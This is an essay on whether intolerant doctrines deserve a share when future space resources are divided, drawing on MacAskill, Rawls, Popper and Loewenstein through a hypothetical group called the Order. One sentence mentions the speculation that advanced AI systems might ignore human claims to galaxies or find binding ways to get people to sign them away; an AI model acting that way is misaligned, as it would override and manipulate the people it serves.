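# Whether intolerant doctrines should get their own share when future resources are divided

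## The question: dividing the future among rival value systems

Several writers on humanity's long-term future have proposed that people who settle space should divide its resources among groups with different values and let each group run its own part. A group's *doctrine*, or value system, is its set of views about what is good and how people should live. Its *share* is the part of space it receives, which could be as large as a cluster of galaxies. Splitting everything into shares is called a *partition*. The alternative is for all the groups to rule the whole together.

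Any partition has to deal with doctrines whose holders claim a freedom for themselves that they would deny to everyone else. It must settle whether such people should receive a share on the same terms as others and, if they already have one, when they become a real danger to their neighbours. Political philosophers have long argued over the same problem with sects and parties inside a single state. In space the distances are far greater and a group might hold a galaxy for billions of years, so the effects of tolerating too much or too little could last as long.

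### Why divide space at all

The case for sharing rests partly on how much there is to divide, and it doesn't depend much on getting the astronomy right. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (2018), MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of the effective altruism movement, put the numbers at roughly a hundred billion stars in the Milky Way and ten trillion galaxies, though he said he always forgets them. The essay *Stratified Utopia* (October 2025) puts the observable universe at two trillion galaxies, and cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues in which expanding alien civilisations would leave humanity with between 100,000 and 30 million. For a population of ten billion, these estimates range from a thousand galaxies per person down to one galaxy for every hundred thousand people.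 Even the lowest estimate gives each person about a million stars, if the average galaxy resembles the Milky Way.

Abundance alone is not a reason to divide the future, though, because if everyone would eventually want the same future, they could build it together. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives several reasons to doubt that they would. People with very different outlooks now agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Once technology lets people pursue their final aims with precision, those aims diverge. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasant experience is good for a person, might aim for a state of undifferentiated bliss in which hardly any preferences remain. Someone who thinks a good life means having one's preferences satisfied would see little value in that state.

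Present moral agreement also comes partly from pressure to conform. People with unusual moral views find it harder to trade and cooperate, so they sometimes change their views. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after intense pressure from the US federal government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Humanity has also done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who have each walked ten metres from the same spot must still be close together, so their closeness is almost no evidence of where they will be after a hundred miles.

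MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to correct many errors of fact and reasoning, but they doubt that this would be enough to bring rival value systems together. They point out that people might ask their AI advisers to reason only within a favoured creed, much as politicians pick advisers who share their outlook. Their main argument is a dilemma. If there is an objective moral truth, it may well seem alien to most people, and they may not care to act on it. If there is none, people who start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways have no particular reason to reach the same conclusions.

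I would not be the first reader to find this more persuasive against complete agreement than against partial agreement.

 

Partition only needs the weaker conclusion, that some large disagreements will outlast reflection, and for that the reasons look good enough.

Lasting disagreement is a good reason to divide resources mainly when groups want different galaxies or want them for different uses, as they often would. Some groups may care about places near Earth while others are indifferent to location, some may want resources soon while others can wait, and some may accept more risk than others. Each group can then give up what it values little for what it values a lot.

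### Three versions of the proposal

MacAskill described a loose version of the idea in a January 2018 interview, published as *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He wanted humanity to spend perhaps ten thousand years in a "long reflection", thinking about what is valuable before committing itself to any one kind of civilisation. If some questions were still open at the end, he suggested, part of civilisation could pursue art and ordinary human flourishing while other large parts pursued pure bliss.

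By September of that year he had a more definite scheme. Speaking to the Future of Life Institute, he imagined giving each of ten billion living people a ten-billionth of the universe, perhaps a thousand galaxies, and letting them trade. He thought this would turn out pretty well, but he worried that people might not be able to enforce the division far into the future and that, if there is a correct answer about what matters, many owners might miss it. Under this scheme nobody has to show that their values are good, or even harmless, to receive a share.

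The 2025 essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse describes an unequal division. Suppose most people hold fairly common-sense views about a good future, and a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority could turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia while the utilitarians took every other galaxy within reach. Each side would get a future close to the best it can imagine, although the utilitarians would have far more space. The essay notes that there is much less to gain from trade when two groups both want as much as possible of everything, without limit. Similar groups can therefore gain less from trade than dissimilar ones. For example, people who worship rival gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

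*Stratified Utopia* works out a similar arrangement in more detail. It distinguishes "mundane" values, such as raising children or being admired by one's peers, from "exotic" ones, such as maximising total wellbeing across the cosmos. Mundane values get the resources near Earth, while exotic values get the distant galaxies, which are divided into shells with the more exotic values farther out. Firewalls stop information from the outer shells reaching the inner ones.

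A small model in the essay shows where the gain comes from. Let *x* be the fraction of nearby resources that goes to exotic values, and *y* the fraction of distant resources that does. The two sides then score outcomes as follows:

- mundane values: 100(1 − *x*) + (1 − *y*)
- exotic values: *x* + 100*y*

If each side takes half of everything, both score 50.5. If the mundane side takes everything nearby and the exotic side takes everything distant, both score 100. Each gives up something it values a hundredth as much as what it receives. Standard theories of bargaining select this division.

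*Stratified Utopia* nevertheless gives such a future only about a 5% chance. It multiplies four rough guesses: 75% that resources go to whoever values them most, 50% that both kinds of value have comparable influence when the division happens, 45% that they still want different resources by then, and 30% that the division lasts. The paper offers these numbers reluctantly, and they are too uncertain to rely on heavily. The lowest is the chance that the division lasts. It could fail because agreements become impossible to enforce, or because attack turns out to be easier than defence, and a neighbour who wanted other people's shares would make either problem worse.

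All three versions, like any argument about who should get a share, must assume that someone can protect those shares. The essay *On Owning Galaxies* questions whether human property in galaxies would mean anything to advanced AI systems, which might respect one another's claims and ignore ours, or find some legally binding way to get people to sign everything away. MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful because they think superintelligence could make contracts unbreakable.

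The other doubt is that a partition can leave every owner worse off by their own values unless the owners also find ways to act together. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each owner can fill it with simulated copies of themselves or with something that all million owners value, such as flourishing civilisations. Each values a galaxy of their own copies a thousand times as much as a galaxy devoted to the common good, and other people's copies hardly at all. Acting alone, each chooses copies and gets a thousand units of value. If they all chose the common good, each would get a million.

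### Three kinds of intolerance

The trades in the examples so far work because each group cares mostly about what happens in its own part of space. Replies to critics of *Stratified Utopia* conceded that the scheme has trouble when this is not the case, as with people who want the Third Temple on the Temple Mount and people who would mourn the loss of the Al-Aqsa Mosque that stands there. The replies treated such conflicts as exceptions. Some intolerant doctrines, however, are mainly concerned with other people's lives, and no number of distant galaxies will persuade their followers to give up that concern.

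An *intolerant doctrine* denies others the equal freedom its holders claim for themselves. The definition covers any group that holds such a doctrine, whether or not its members act on it.

Some intolerant groups try to persuade others that unbelievers should have no right to worship or govern themselves, and do nothing else to bring this about. Outsiders may find this insulting or worrying, but they remain as free as before.

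Other intolerant doctrines oppress their own members. They might punish dissent, forbid people to leave, or raise children to know of no other way of life. Giving such a doctrine its own share could make the oppression worse, because it separates the victims from anyone who might help them. The problem is worst with a *sealed share*, which its holders govern alone and which is meant neither to affect other shares nor to be affected by them.

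An intolerant doctrine is *expansionist* if it also aims to forcibly govern or convert people outside its own share. Its holders need not be cruel at home, and they may believe that conquest would benefit the conquered.

One group can do all of these things, or move from preaching to conquest as it grows stronger. They are still worth distinguishing because evidence of one is weak evidence of another. A harsh government, for example, may have no interest in its neighbours. The chief concern here is the risk that a doctrine will harm people outside its share. Oppression within a share is also grave, and some writers would not leave it to the holders. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) includes the creation of vast suffering inside a single star system among the harms that a common enforcer should prevent everywhere. But someone could oppose outside interference in a group's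 internal life and still want protection from that group, so the two questions need separate answers.

### Two grounds for a share

One possible reason an intolerant group would have a claim to galaxies is that its members are people, and people are owed a fair share of what nobody has yet used. MacAskill's division into ten-billionths fits this reasoning because it gives each of ten billion people a portion regardless of their beliefs, even repugnant ones.

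Another reason to give a doctrine a share is that it might be true. Someone unsure which moral view is correct could hedge by giving each some resources. MacAskill also raised this possibility with the Future of Life Institute, suggesting that people might divide resources among moral views in proportion to how likely they think each is to be right. He counted this among the hard questions to leave to people with more time to think.

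These grounds can give very different results. A doctrine with a billion followers and no good arguments would get a large share if resources were divided by number of followers, but a small one if they were divided by credence. A view that only three philosophers hold might do better under credence. Uncertainty also doesn't always lead to a division. *Stratified Utopia* notes that someone who acts only on the view they find most likely would give everything to a doctrine with 51% of their credence and nothing to its rival with 49%.

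Arguments for toleration mainly concern what people are owed. They support letting people live by their own convictions even when those convictions are mistaken, so they don't help us decide how likely a doctrine is to be true. A very low credence in a doctrine also does not reduce what its followers are owed as people.

### An example: the Order

Suppose humanity divides the accessible universe into a thousand equal shares and gives ten of them to a group called the Order, because 1% of people belong to it. The Order believes, and says openly, that everyone should live under its rule. It has attacked nobody.

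If the shares had been divided by credence, and those in charge of the division had given the Order's doctrine a one-in-a-million chance of being right, the Order would have received a thousandth of one share. It has ten shares because its members count as much as anyone else.

The other groups own 990 shares. Refusing the Order its ten would make them only about 1% richer, so greed is a weak motive for exclusion. Fear is a stronger motive, because the others would lose everything if the Order used its ten shares to conquer them. Counted in resources alone, a 1% chance of conquest is an expected loss of about ten shares, as much as the others would gain by excluding the Order. This count omits a lot, including what the Order's members lose if they are wrongly excluded.

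Nobody in the example knows whether the Order would use force if it could. Its doctrine says that everyone should live under its rule, but it could pursue that goal by persuasion alone, however long that took, or by building a fleet to impose its rule. John Rawls would have the others leave the Order alone until they had good reason to think their own security and free institutions were in danger. Karl Popper's warning that unlimited tolerance can destroy tolerance suggests that by then they may have waited too long.

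## Rawls: tolerate the intolerant until security is at stake

In section 35 of *A Theory of Justice*, the American philosopher John Rawls (1999) asks whether justice requires people to tolerate those who would not tolerate them. He worked out his answer for a single country with a single constitution. His examples include political parties that would suppress constitutional liberties as soon as they had the power, and university teachers who reject intellectual freedom. He argues through the case of a religious sect and says that the argument extends to the others "with appropriate alterations". Applying it to owners of galaxies would require more alterations than most cases, so it helps to see the original argument in full first.

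The sect rejects a principle that Rawls has already defended, equal liberty of conscience. He asks what rules people would choose in an "original position", where nobody knows what religion, if any, they hold or whether most people share it. He thinks they would insist on equal liberty. Someone who let the dominant religion persecute the rest, in the hope of belonging to it, would be gambling with their own convictions, which nobody who took them seriously would do. They would also refuse to let each person's freedom depend on what produces the most satisfaction overall, because that calculation might one day favour restricting their own. Some utilitarians reply that the calculation, properly done, always favours liberty. Rawls answers that in that case people lose nothing by guaranteeing liberty directly.

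### Whether the intolerant may complain

Rawls thinks an intolerant sect has no title to complain when others do not tolerate it. He uses "complaint" to mean a protest that someone has broken a principle both sides accept, and a sect that would silence others has no such principle to appeal to when they silence it.

The believer may reply that he asks nothing for himself that he denies to others, because he holds everyone, himself included, to the principle that all should obey God and accept the truth. Rawls grants that this principle is perfectly general, but it does not settle who decides what God requires. Two people can agree that everyone must obey God and still disagree about whether a bishop, a king or nobody may enforce an interpretation. In the original position, no one would let someone else decide what God requires of them. Even a person who accepts a religious authority as infallible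 uses their own liberty in accepting it, and remains free to change their mind.

Even if the sect has no right to complain, it doesn't follow that the tolerant may suppress it. *Toleration* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, identifies this inference as the fallacy Rawls wanted to expose. A thief who does not believe in property can't consistently protest when someone takes his coat, but a court should still make that person return it. Similarly, other people may have a complaint when the sect has none, because denying anyone equal liberty without sufficient reason is an injustice, and any citizen can object to an injustice. The citizens of a just society also have a duty to uphold its constitution, even when some of their neighbours are disposed to act unjustly.

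### When the tolerant may restrict them

Rawls begins his second question with self-defence. He argues that everyone in the original position would agree to a right of self-preservation, and that justice does not require people to stand by while others destroy the basis of their existence. The harder case is a sect that is no immediate danger to anyone. The state can make the sect's members respect other people's liberty, like everyone else, but Rawls sees no reason to take away their freedom while the constitution is secure.

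Rawls's conclusion, the *security condition*, is that the tolerant may restrict the intolerant only if they sincerely believe, and have good reason to believe, that their own security and their free institutions are in danger.

Sincerity excludes pretexts. A majority that wants a sect's land, or simply dislikes its customs, cannot invoke a danger it doesn't believe in.

Sincere people can panic, so Rawls also asks for good reason. In section 34, he says the evidence must be of a kind everyone can accept, drawn from ordinary observation and uncontroversial science, and must show that harm to public order is "reasonably certain or imminent". A mere possibility is never enough, and sometimes even a probability is not. Rawls illustrates this with Rousseau, who would not tolerate religions that teach there is no salvation outside the church. Rousseau thought people could not live in peace with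 neighbours they believed to be damned, and would have to torment or convert them. Rawls replies that experience has not confirmed this, and that no psychological argument made in advance of experience, however plausible, is enough to abandon toleration. Many intolerant doctrines look dangerous for the same reason Rousseau gave, that the belief seems to demand violence.

Section 35 also speaks of "considerable risks", which sounds like a lower bar than near certainty, and Rawls does not reconcile the two phrases.

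The last part of Rawls's condition requires a danger to security "and" free institutions, but elsewhere in the section he seems to treat a danger to either as enough. He first grants the tolerant the right to act where their own security requires it, and later where preserving equal liberty requires it. Inside one country the difference hardly matters, since a sect that seized the state would endanger both. With separate shares, a neighbour might endanger only security, by destroying a free society's settlements without any prospect of governing them. The more natural reading is that Rawls allows a response to either danger, because he bases the right on self-preservation, and a society keeps that right even if its institutions are robust.

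### For what ends

When the tolerant have a right to restrict the intolerant, Rawls says they may use it only to protect equal liberty under a just constitution, not to maximise total liberty. He would forbid silencing 1% of citizens to make the other 99% slightly freer, even if total freedom went up, just as he forbids sacrificing a few people for a greater sum of satisfaction. Only the liberty of the intolerant may be limited, and only for the sake of principles that they too would have accepted in the original position.

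The Order is the imaginary group that wants everyone to live under its rule. To decide whether to exclude it, someone who maximises expected resources would weigh what the other groups might lose to conquest against what they would gain from its exclusion. Rawls would first ask whether anyone had good reason to believe that security or equal liberty was in danger. If nobody did, he would not count the gain from exclusion.

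### Why Rawls expects patience to work

Rawls's patience rests partly on a prediction that an intolerant sect in a just society will tend to become tolerant. He thinks people whose liberties a just constitution protects, and who benefit from it, will usually come to feel some allegiance to it over time. He therefore tells the tolerant to remember how strong their institutions are, and not to assume that every move away from justice will succeed unchecked.

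Rawls attaches two provisos. The sect must not be so strong at the outset that it can impose its will, and it must not grow so fast that allegiance has no time to form. Where either proviso fails, he says, there is "a practical dilemma which philosophy alone cannot resolve", and whether to restrict the sect depends on the circumstances. This leaves open the most worrying cases, in which the sect is already strong or growing fast. The claim that sects soften in this way also needs evidence, and Rawls supports it with a psychological principle rather than a record of cases.

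### Containing doctrines "like war and disease"

Rawls sounded less patient in *Political Liberalism* (1993), his later book on how people with deeply different beliefs can support the same institutions. He wrote that doctrines rejecting democratic freedoms seem to be a permanent fact of life, which leaves society with the practical task of containing them "like war and disease". Pennanen points out in *Political Liberalism and the Preventive Containment of Unreasonable Beliefs and Behavior* that Rawls never specified what containing them involves.

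*Can Rawlsian Containment of Hateful Viewpoints Be Effective?* distinguishes two natural readings of the comparison to disease. Containing a disease can mean preventing any outbreak, or stopping an outbreak from getting worse. Scholars of Rawls tend to read him in the second sense, which fits section 35 better, since prevention could mean acting against a doctrine long before it endangered anyone. In the book where he makes the comparison, Rawls also holds that suppressing even subversive political speech partly suspends democracy, and he permits it only in a constitutional crisis.

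The philosopher Jonathan Quong has defended a more active policy of containment. By this he means measures whose main purpose is to stop the spread of ideas that deny that society should be a fair system of cooperation, that citizens are free and equal, or that reasonable people will disagree about how to live. For example, a state practises containment when it interferes with what a private school teaches in order to keep such ideas from spreading. Police officers who prevent a lynching by the Ku Klux Klan are not practising containment, because they are protecting the victim's basic rights.

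Such measures seem to violate freedom of speech or parents' right to educate their children. Quong answers that rights exist to serve the ideal of free and equal citizens, so they do not protect activities whose main aim is to deny that ideal. In the 3:16am interview *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, he compared a neo-Nazi march to theft. He argued that nobody has a protected right to march for the view that some citizens lack equal standing, just as nobody has a protected right to take other people's justly held property on the ground that their interests don't matter. People with unreasonable views otherwise keep the normal rights of citizens, and a government needs extremely compelling reasons to restrict their use of basic rights.

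Quong also wants governments to consider how real a threat is, and he thinks reclusive communities such as the Amish pose none to the wider society. This is the closest anyone in the debate comes to discussing a sealed share. He would still sometimes interfere with these communities' schooling, because an education that stunts children's sense of justice wrongs them even if it endangers no one else.

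Pennanen collects several objections. Michele Bocchiola doubts that a state can tell how serious such threats are, or even whether they are real, and worries that the policy would apply to harmless customs. Martha Nussbaum argues that major religions could fail the Rawlsian test of reasonableness even though their members respect their fellow citizens. Cass Sunstein's work on group discussion suggests that people shut out of public debate keep talking among themselves and become more extreme. Matt Sleat argues that people deciding how to cut a cake fairly can ignore someone who wants all of it, but that this does not explain why they may force him to follow the rule they choose.

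Pennanen concludes that Quong's case ultimately depends on the size of the threat, as it did for Rawls. That seems right, because Rawls's own condition already permits a response when the threat is large. The claim that there is no right to be unreasonable makes a difference mainly when the threat is small, where it could leave harmless people without protection.

However, waiting can make intolerant groups harder to contain. *Can Rawlsian Containment of Hateful Viewpoints Be Effective?* interprets Rawls as requiring a widespread, sincere and reasoned belief that the constitution is in danger, and observes that by the time a society reaches that point it is "very late". The people the state then tries to contain may be numerous and used to public disapproval, and they have little reason to give way. Rawls himself asks for public evidence without saying how many people must believe it, so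 the delay may be shorter under his own standard, but the problem would remain.

One response is to act earlier, with milder measures. Badano and Nuti (2024), in *Politicizing Political Liberalism*, would let the state use tools such as school curricula at any time to keep illiberal views from growing. If liberal democracy starts to weaken, they want ordinary citizens, party members and city governments to push back, for example by pressing relatives and colleagues to reconsider. They reserve legal repression for real threats to existing institutions. Vallier (2025), reviewing the book in *Gabriele Badano and Alasia Nuti*, objects that even pressure from citizens could destroy trust, and that people would use it to dismiss reasonable objections they had mislabelled as unreasonable. He thinks this happened during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that officials strengthened the populist movements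 they opposed by silencing discussion of lockdowns.

### Tolerating citizens who do threaten stability

In *Vertical Toleration as a Liberal Ideal*, the philosopher Catriona McKinnon (2013) argues that a just state should tolerate some law-abiding groups even though they threaten its stability. She imagines a just state called Liberalia, where some men wear bowler hats as a religious practice. "Milliners" want the law to make every man wear one in public, while "Secularists" want the law to forbid it. The state should punish members of either group who assault people over their hats as criminals. Her argument concerns the "passive" members, who obey the law but would oppress the others if they had the power.

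These people endanger nobody's safety, so Rawls's remarks about imminent threats do not settle what to do about them. They still harm Liberalia. When secularists recruit, fewer citizens support the just state freely, and it may come to depend on force. The men who wear hats also learn that many fellow citizens do not regard them as equals, which can erode their self-respect. McKinnon concludes that the state should oppose what the passive groups do. It may teach children that leaving a religion is no crime, and it may ban discrimination at work. But it should not stop the groups from speaking, organising or recruiting, because they violate no one's rights. She adds that refusing to tolerate such people would end Rawls's hope of winning them over.

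Her argument distinguishes weakening support for free institutions from a danger that someone will overthrow them, though people tend to call both a "threat". It is most persuasive for groups that stay weak. She stipulates that the campaign to change the law in Liberalia can never succeed, but intolerant parties in real democracies sometimes win elections.

### What carries over to separate shares

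All of this concerns people who live together. A sect's members use the same courts as everyone else, their children may go to the same schools, and the police can reach them. The holders of a sealed share have none of these ties to outsiders. Badano and Nuti leave war and other international dangers out of their theory as a separate problem, and Rawls wrote another book, *The Law of Peoples*, about relations between societies.

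Rawls's argument that an intolerant group may not be suppressed merely because it has no standing to complain still applies in space. The argument depends on what tolerant people's own principles require of them, and distance doesn't change that. But an intolerant group may have standing to complain if it is denied a share of resources, because a doctrine that denies others equal freedom need not deny them equal property. A group might believe that everyone should worship alike and also that every person has an equal claim to the galaxies. If others refused it a share, it could appeal to a principle it accepts. An expansionist group that meant to seize everyone else's shares could not make that appeal.

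The original position also applies here. People who did not know which doctrine they would hold would not want their share to depend on the majority's approval, but they also would not know whether they would be born under rulers who forbid them to leave. Rawls lets associations run their own internal life and discipline on the condition that members have a real choice about staying, and he does not let the law treat leaving a faith as an offence. A sealed share without a right of exit fails this condition even if its neighbours are safe, so his case for leaving a sect alone does not justify sealing its territory.

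There is much less reason to expect the intolerant to soften. That expectation relied on people enjoying the benefits of a just constitution, but the holders of a sealed share live under a constitution they made themselves, and their children may know no other. They gain only peace and secure borders from outsiders, which could make them loyal to the treaty that guarantees the borders without making them value anyone's freedom of conscience.

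Separation does remove some dangers. The secularists of Liberalia weaken the country by recruiting their neighbours and insulting the men they want to control, and a group behind a working seal can do neither. It also cannot convert a majority and then take over by vote, which is how an intolerant party captures a democracy. Its population and industry can grow only as far as its share allows, so Rawls's second proviso, about sects that grow too fast, is easier to satisfy than it is inside a country.

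Rawls assumes, with little need to say so, that the tolerant can safely wait, and this is his most doubtful premise when future resources are being divided. A well-run state is normally stronger than any sect within it, so it can wait for good evidence and then make arrests. Once a group controls galaxies, restricting it might mean a war against an opponent that has had a million years to prepare unobserved. If the division was the last good chance to act, waiting for proof of danger amounts to deciding never to act. But people who can easily defend their own borders have no need to attack anyone and can be as patient as Rawls would like.

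### Is refusing a share a restriction of liberty?

The security condition limits when the tolerant may restrict the freedom of the intolerant. Arguably, refusing a group a share takes away no freedom, so the condition would not apply. Nobody owns the distant galaxies yet, so a group that receives none loses nothing it had, and its members can still pray, publish and meet. On this view a share is like a grant, which the giver may refuse to applicants it distrusts.

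The philosopher T. M. Scanlon draws something like this distinction in *The Difficulty of Tolerance*. He holds that a society with a religious qualification for public office could be neither tolerant nor just, but he does not think the same of every kind of state support for religion. Britain funds some denominational schools and not others. Scanlon thinks the range of schools it funds is too narrow, but he does not accept that every such system must be intolerant.

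A share in an equal division is more like the office than the school grant. Both a share and an office are benefits that nobody owns before receiving them, and barring people from an office because of their religion is still intolerant. Rawls says that the state may attach no "penalties or disabilities" to any religious affiliation. Giving a ten-billionth of the universe to each of ten billion people except the members of one faith would impose such a disability.

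If shares instead went to doctrines in proportion to how likely they were to be true, a tiny share would express a low opinion of the doctrine, but it would not deny its followers anything they had a personal claim to. But a Rawlsian government could not divide resources that way, because it has no authority to judge religious and philosophical doctrines. Individuals could do so with resources they already owned.

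Much also depends on what the refusal involves. If the others would have to build ships and carry the group to its galaxies, refusing looks like withholding help. If the group has its own ships, the others would have to stop it by force, which would restrict what its members can do.

In a fully divided universe, the excluded people would have to live in someone else's share, under someone else's laws. If that share had a liberal constitution, they would keep their freedom to worship, speak and organise, and they could have as much personal wealth as anyone. They would lose the power to govern a territory together, which Rawls doesn't promise to any sect. So it matters whether the others are refusing them wealth or the power to govern. Refusing them wealth is hard to defend on Rawls's principles. As McKinnon summarises them, economic resources should be distributed so that the worst-off are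 as well off as possible, and people left with nothing because of their beliefs would be the worst-off. Refusing a group unchecked power over people who cannot leave is much easier to defend, provided that every group is refused it, including the well-liked ones.

Toleration alone does not entitle anyone to a share of future resources. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration* defines tolerating something as judging it negatively, having the power to suppress it, and deliberately holding back. Giving people resources goes further than holding back, so a claim to a share needs another basis, such as the equal standing of persons. If people have that claim, refusing them a share because of their doctrine restricts them, and those who refuse need the kind of reason that Rawls's security condition demands.

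### The Order's ten shares

Rawls would let the other groups refuse the Order its ten shares only if they sincerely and with good reason believe that they or their free institutions are in danger. Their fear is probably sincere, since they have so little to gain from excluding the Order. Their reasons are weaker, because the Order has attacked nobody and their only evidence is its doctrine. They would repeat Rousseau's mistake if they inferred from the doctrine alone that the Order will try conquest. The Order should therefore receive its shares on the day of the division.

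The Order also starts out too weak to impose its will, with 10 shares against the others' 990. This comparison could mislead, because only developed galaxies add to military strength. If the Order developed all ten of its shares while the others had developed only 1% of theirs, the two sides would be about equal. The others would therefore have good reason to monitor how fast it was building. A large fleet with no plausible defensive use would be evidence of a threat to their security in a way that the Order's creed is not.

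The Order has a much weaker claim to permanently closed borders. The other groups could refuse that request without judging its religion, by requiring every group to let anyone leave and to let outsiders see enough to tell whether a threat is developing. These terms would restore part of what Rawls assumed when he advised patience. But the Order might reject them as an intrusion and settle its galaxies anyway. The other groups would then have to decide whether to stop its ships before they had any evidence that it meant to attack.

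## Popper and the case for refusing a share

People who think Rawls waits too long often cite the philosopher Karl Popper, who warned that unlimited tolerance destroys itself. The warning is one paragraph of an endnote, and many who quote it leave out half. The full paragraph gives less support for excluding intolerant groups than they suppose, so the best case for refusing these groups a share must also draw on other writers.

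### Note 4 to chapter 7

The paragraph comes from note 4 to chapter 7 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. The website Afterall reprints the note as *Karl Popper on the Paradoxes of Tolerance and Democracy* (1945). Popper discusses three paradoxes there. Complete freedom leads to very great restraint because it leaves the bully free to enslave the meek, an argument Popper also finds in Plato in a slightly different form. Majority rule allows a majority to choose a tyrant. If a tolerant society tolerates even the intolerant and will not defend itself against them, they will destroy both the tolerant and tolerance.

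In each case, a principle without limits permits someone to abolish it. Popper thought people could easily avoid all three paradoxes, without giving up freedom, democracy or tolerance, by demanding a government that protects its citizens equally, answers to the public, and tolerates everyone who is prepared to tolerate others in return.

Popper thought suppressing intolerant philosophies would be "most unwise" as long as argument could counter them and public opinion could keep them in check. But he said tolerant people should claim the right to suppress them, by force if necessary, because the intolerant may refuse to argue at all. Their leaders may call argument deceptive, forbid followers to listen to it, and teach them to answer it with "fists or pistols". He also wanted the law to treat incitement to intolerance and persecution as a crime, like incitement to murder, kidnapping or the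 revival of the slave trade.

### A right in reserve or a duty to exclude

Popper can be read as claiming a right that he hopes never to use, or as telling tolerant people to shut out anyone who preaches intolerance. A cartoon widely shared on social media made the second reading popular. Open Inquiry's *The Limits of Toleration*, an essay that draws on Popper's letters and later writings, points out that the cartoon paraphrases most of his paragraph but omits two sentences. Those sentences, about countering intolerance with argument and about fists or pistols, contain the conditions for using force.

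The second reading still has some basis in the text. Popper writes that any movement preaching intolerance "places itself outside the law", and preaching is only speech. The journalist Will Harvie concluded in 2019 that Popper would have banned incitement as well as violence. Open Inquiry replies that murder, kidnapping and slavery are all extreme forms of violence, so Popper must have meant incitement to something comparable. In *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk also thinks the exception covers little more than violence and threats of it.

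This reads Popper a little too narrowly. He wrote "intolerance and persecution", and a movement could urge laws that strip a minority of its civil rights without anyone using violence. He probably would have allowed the state to prosecute that. But prosecuting people who incite persecution is very different from denying a share to everyone who holds their doctrine.

Open Inquiry found that Popper returned to the paradox of tolerance several times, although Mounk says he barely did. In a 1981 essay, Popper wrote that we need not tolerate even the threat of intolerance, and that we must not tolerate it once the threat is getting serious. Refusing tolerance is therefore a right under any such threat, but becomes a duty only when the danger is serious. In the same essay, he would let intolerant groups publish their theories freely as long as they present them as rational proposals. In 1978 he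 had told an editor that he had made the point about the paradox "only incidentally".

Popper therefore supports keeping a right to suppress intolerant doctrines, but using it only when necessary. If the Order is willing to defend its creed in argument and doesn't incite anyone to persecution, he gives the other groups no reason to refuse it a share.

### Where Popper and Rawls differ

Popper looks for a refusal to argue, while Rawls looks for danger to security and free institutions. If a small, unarmed sect burned letters from outsiders and taught its children that reasoning is a trap, Popper would see a warning, but Rawls would see no danger. If another group debated courteously in every forum while building warships, Rawls would have reason to worry before the group showed the sign Popper describes in the note. The 1981 essay narrows this gap by making a serious threat sufficient.

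Popper's sign, the rejection of argument, can appear when a group has only ten members, whereas good evidence of danger may not appear until the group is powerful. But the sign is less reliable than that evidence, because many reclusive communities discourage their members from listening to outsiders and never attack anyone.

Popper and Rawls also differ about why tolerant people should be patient. Popper bases toleration on reciprocity. In a 1963 lecture in Delhi, he said that the tolerant have no obligation to tolerate people who do not reciprocate. He told a story about a jungle community that held all life sacred, including the lives of tigers, and disappeared because the tigers did not spare its members. So his objection to suppressing a group that has done nothing but talk is that it would be unwise. Rawls considers it unjust, because he thinks people's own principles forbid them to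 suppress a sect without good reason, whether or not it reciprocates.

Within a country, these two views usually lead to the same advice. They could lead to different advice when people divide the universe, because whether patience is wise depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could correct it. If people can grant a share later but can never take one back, a follower of Popper might refuse the Order a galaxy while still letting it own a printing press. Rawls could not accept that reason without evidence of danger. This argument from irreversibility is probably the best case for exclusion based on Popper's principles, although he never made it.

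### Arguing with people in a sealed share

Popper's advice to wait depends on argument and public opinion having some effect. In an open society, critics can answer a preacher in public, some followers change their minds, and the rest have to live among neighbours who disapprove. Mounk finds the record encouraging. Fifty years ago, most Americans thought gay sex and interracial marriage were deeply immoral, and today large majorities support same-sex marriage and see nothing wrong with interracial marriage. But Americans on both sides of these questions shared friends, relatives and newspapers.

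A sealed share removes these influences. Critics outside can't reach the followers, and the followers lose nothing when people they never meet or trade with disapprove of them. Popper's warning sign is that leaders forbid their followers to listen to argument. A seal makes this sign much less informative, because everyone behind it is cut off from outside argument, whether they are planning a conquest or pursuing harmless bliss. In *Stratified Utopia*, for example, the people behind the firewalls would be living ordinary lives near Earth.

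Argument could do more before a share was sealed off from outsiders. During the long reflection that MacAskill proposed, a group that refused all discussion would be showing Popper's warning sign, the rejection of argument, while outsiders could still try to argue with it. Argument could also continue after the division if the terms let residents receive outside broadcasts and let dissenters speak, but then the share would no longer be fully sealed.

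A perfect seal would keep outsiders safe from the people behind it without any need to persuade them. If the seal failed, outsiders would have to persuade those people, who by then might have gone a million years without hearing a critic.

### Loewenstein's militant democracy

Karl Loewenstein, a German legal scholar who moved to the United States after the Nazis took power, made a stronger case for acting early. He is the best-known defender of *militant democracy*, the view that a democracy may restrict its declared enemies before they can overthrow it. Loewenstein (1937) argued in *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* that fascists were winning by using democracy's own freedoms. They formed legal parties, entered parliaments and used free speech to discredit the system, while building private armies, which they claimed were for self-protection. Democrats allowed this because they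 thought denying any opinion its rights would betray their principles. When a threatened state finally acted, he wrote, it was usually too late, and fear of civil war paralysed it.

Weimar Germany was his main example. After the murder of Walther Rathenau in 1922, parliament passed a law to protect the republic, but Bavaria openly defied it and the courts weakened it. After the 1930 election, the government could not amend the constitution against extremist parties without those parties' votes. In 1932, a national ban on wearing political uniforms in public lasted less than two months. Mounk objects that the Weimar constitution allowed wide censorship of culture and popular media. A state can have broad powers and use them badly, so both accounts can be true, but this makes it hard to know whether stricter laws would have saved the republic.

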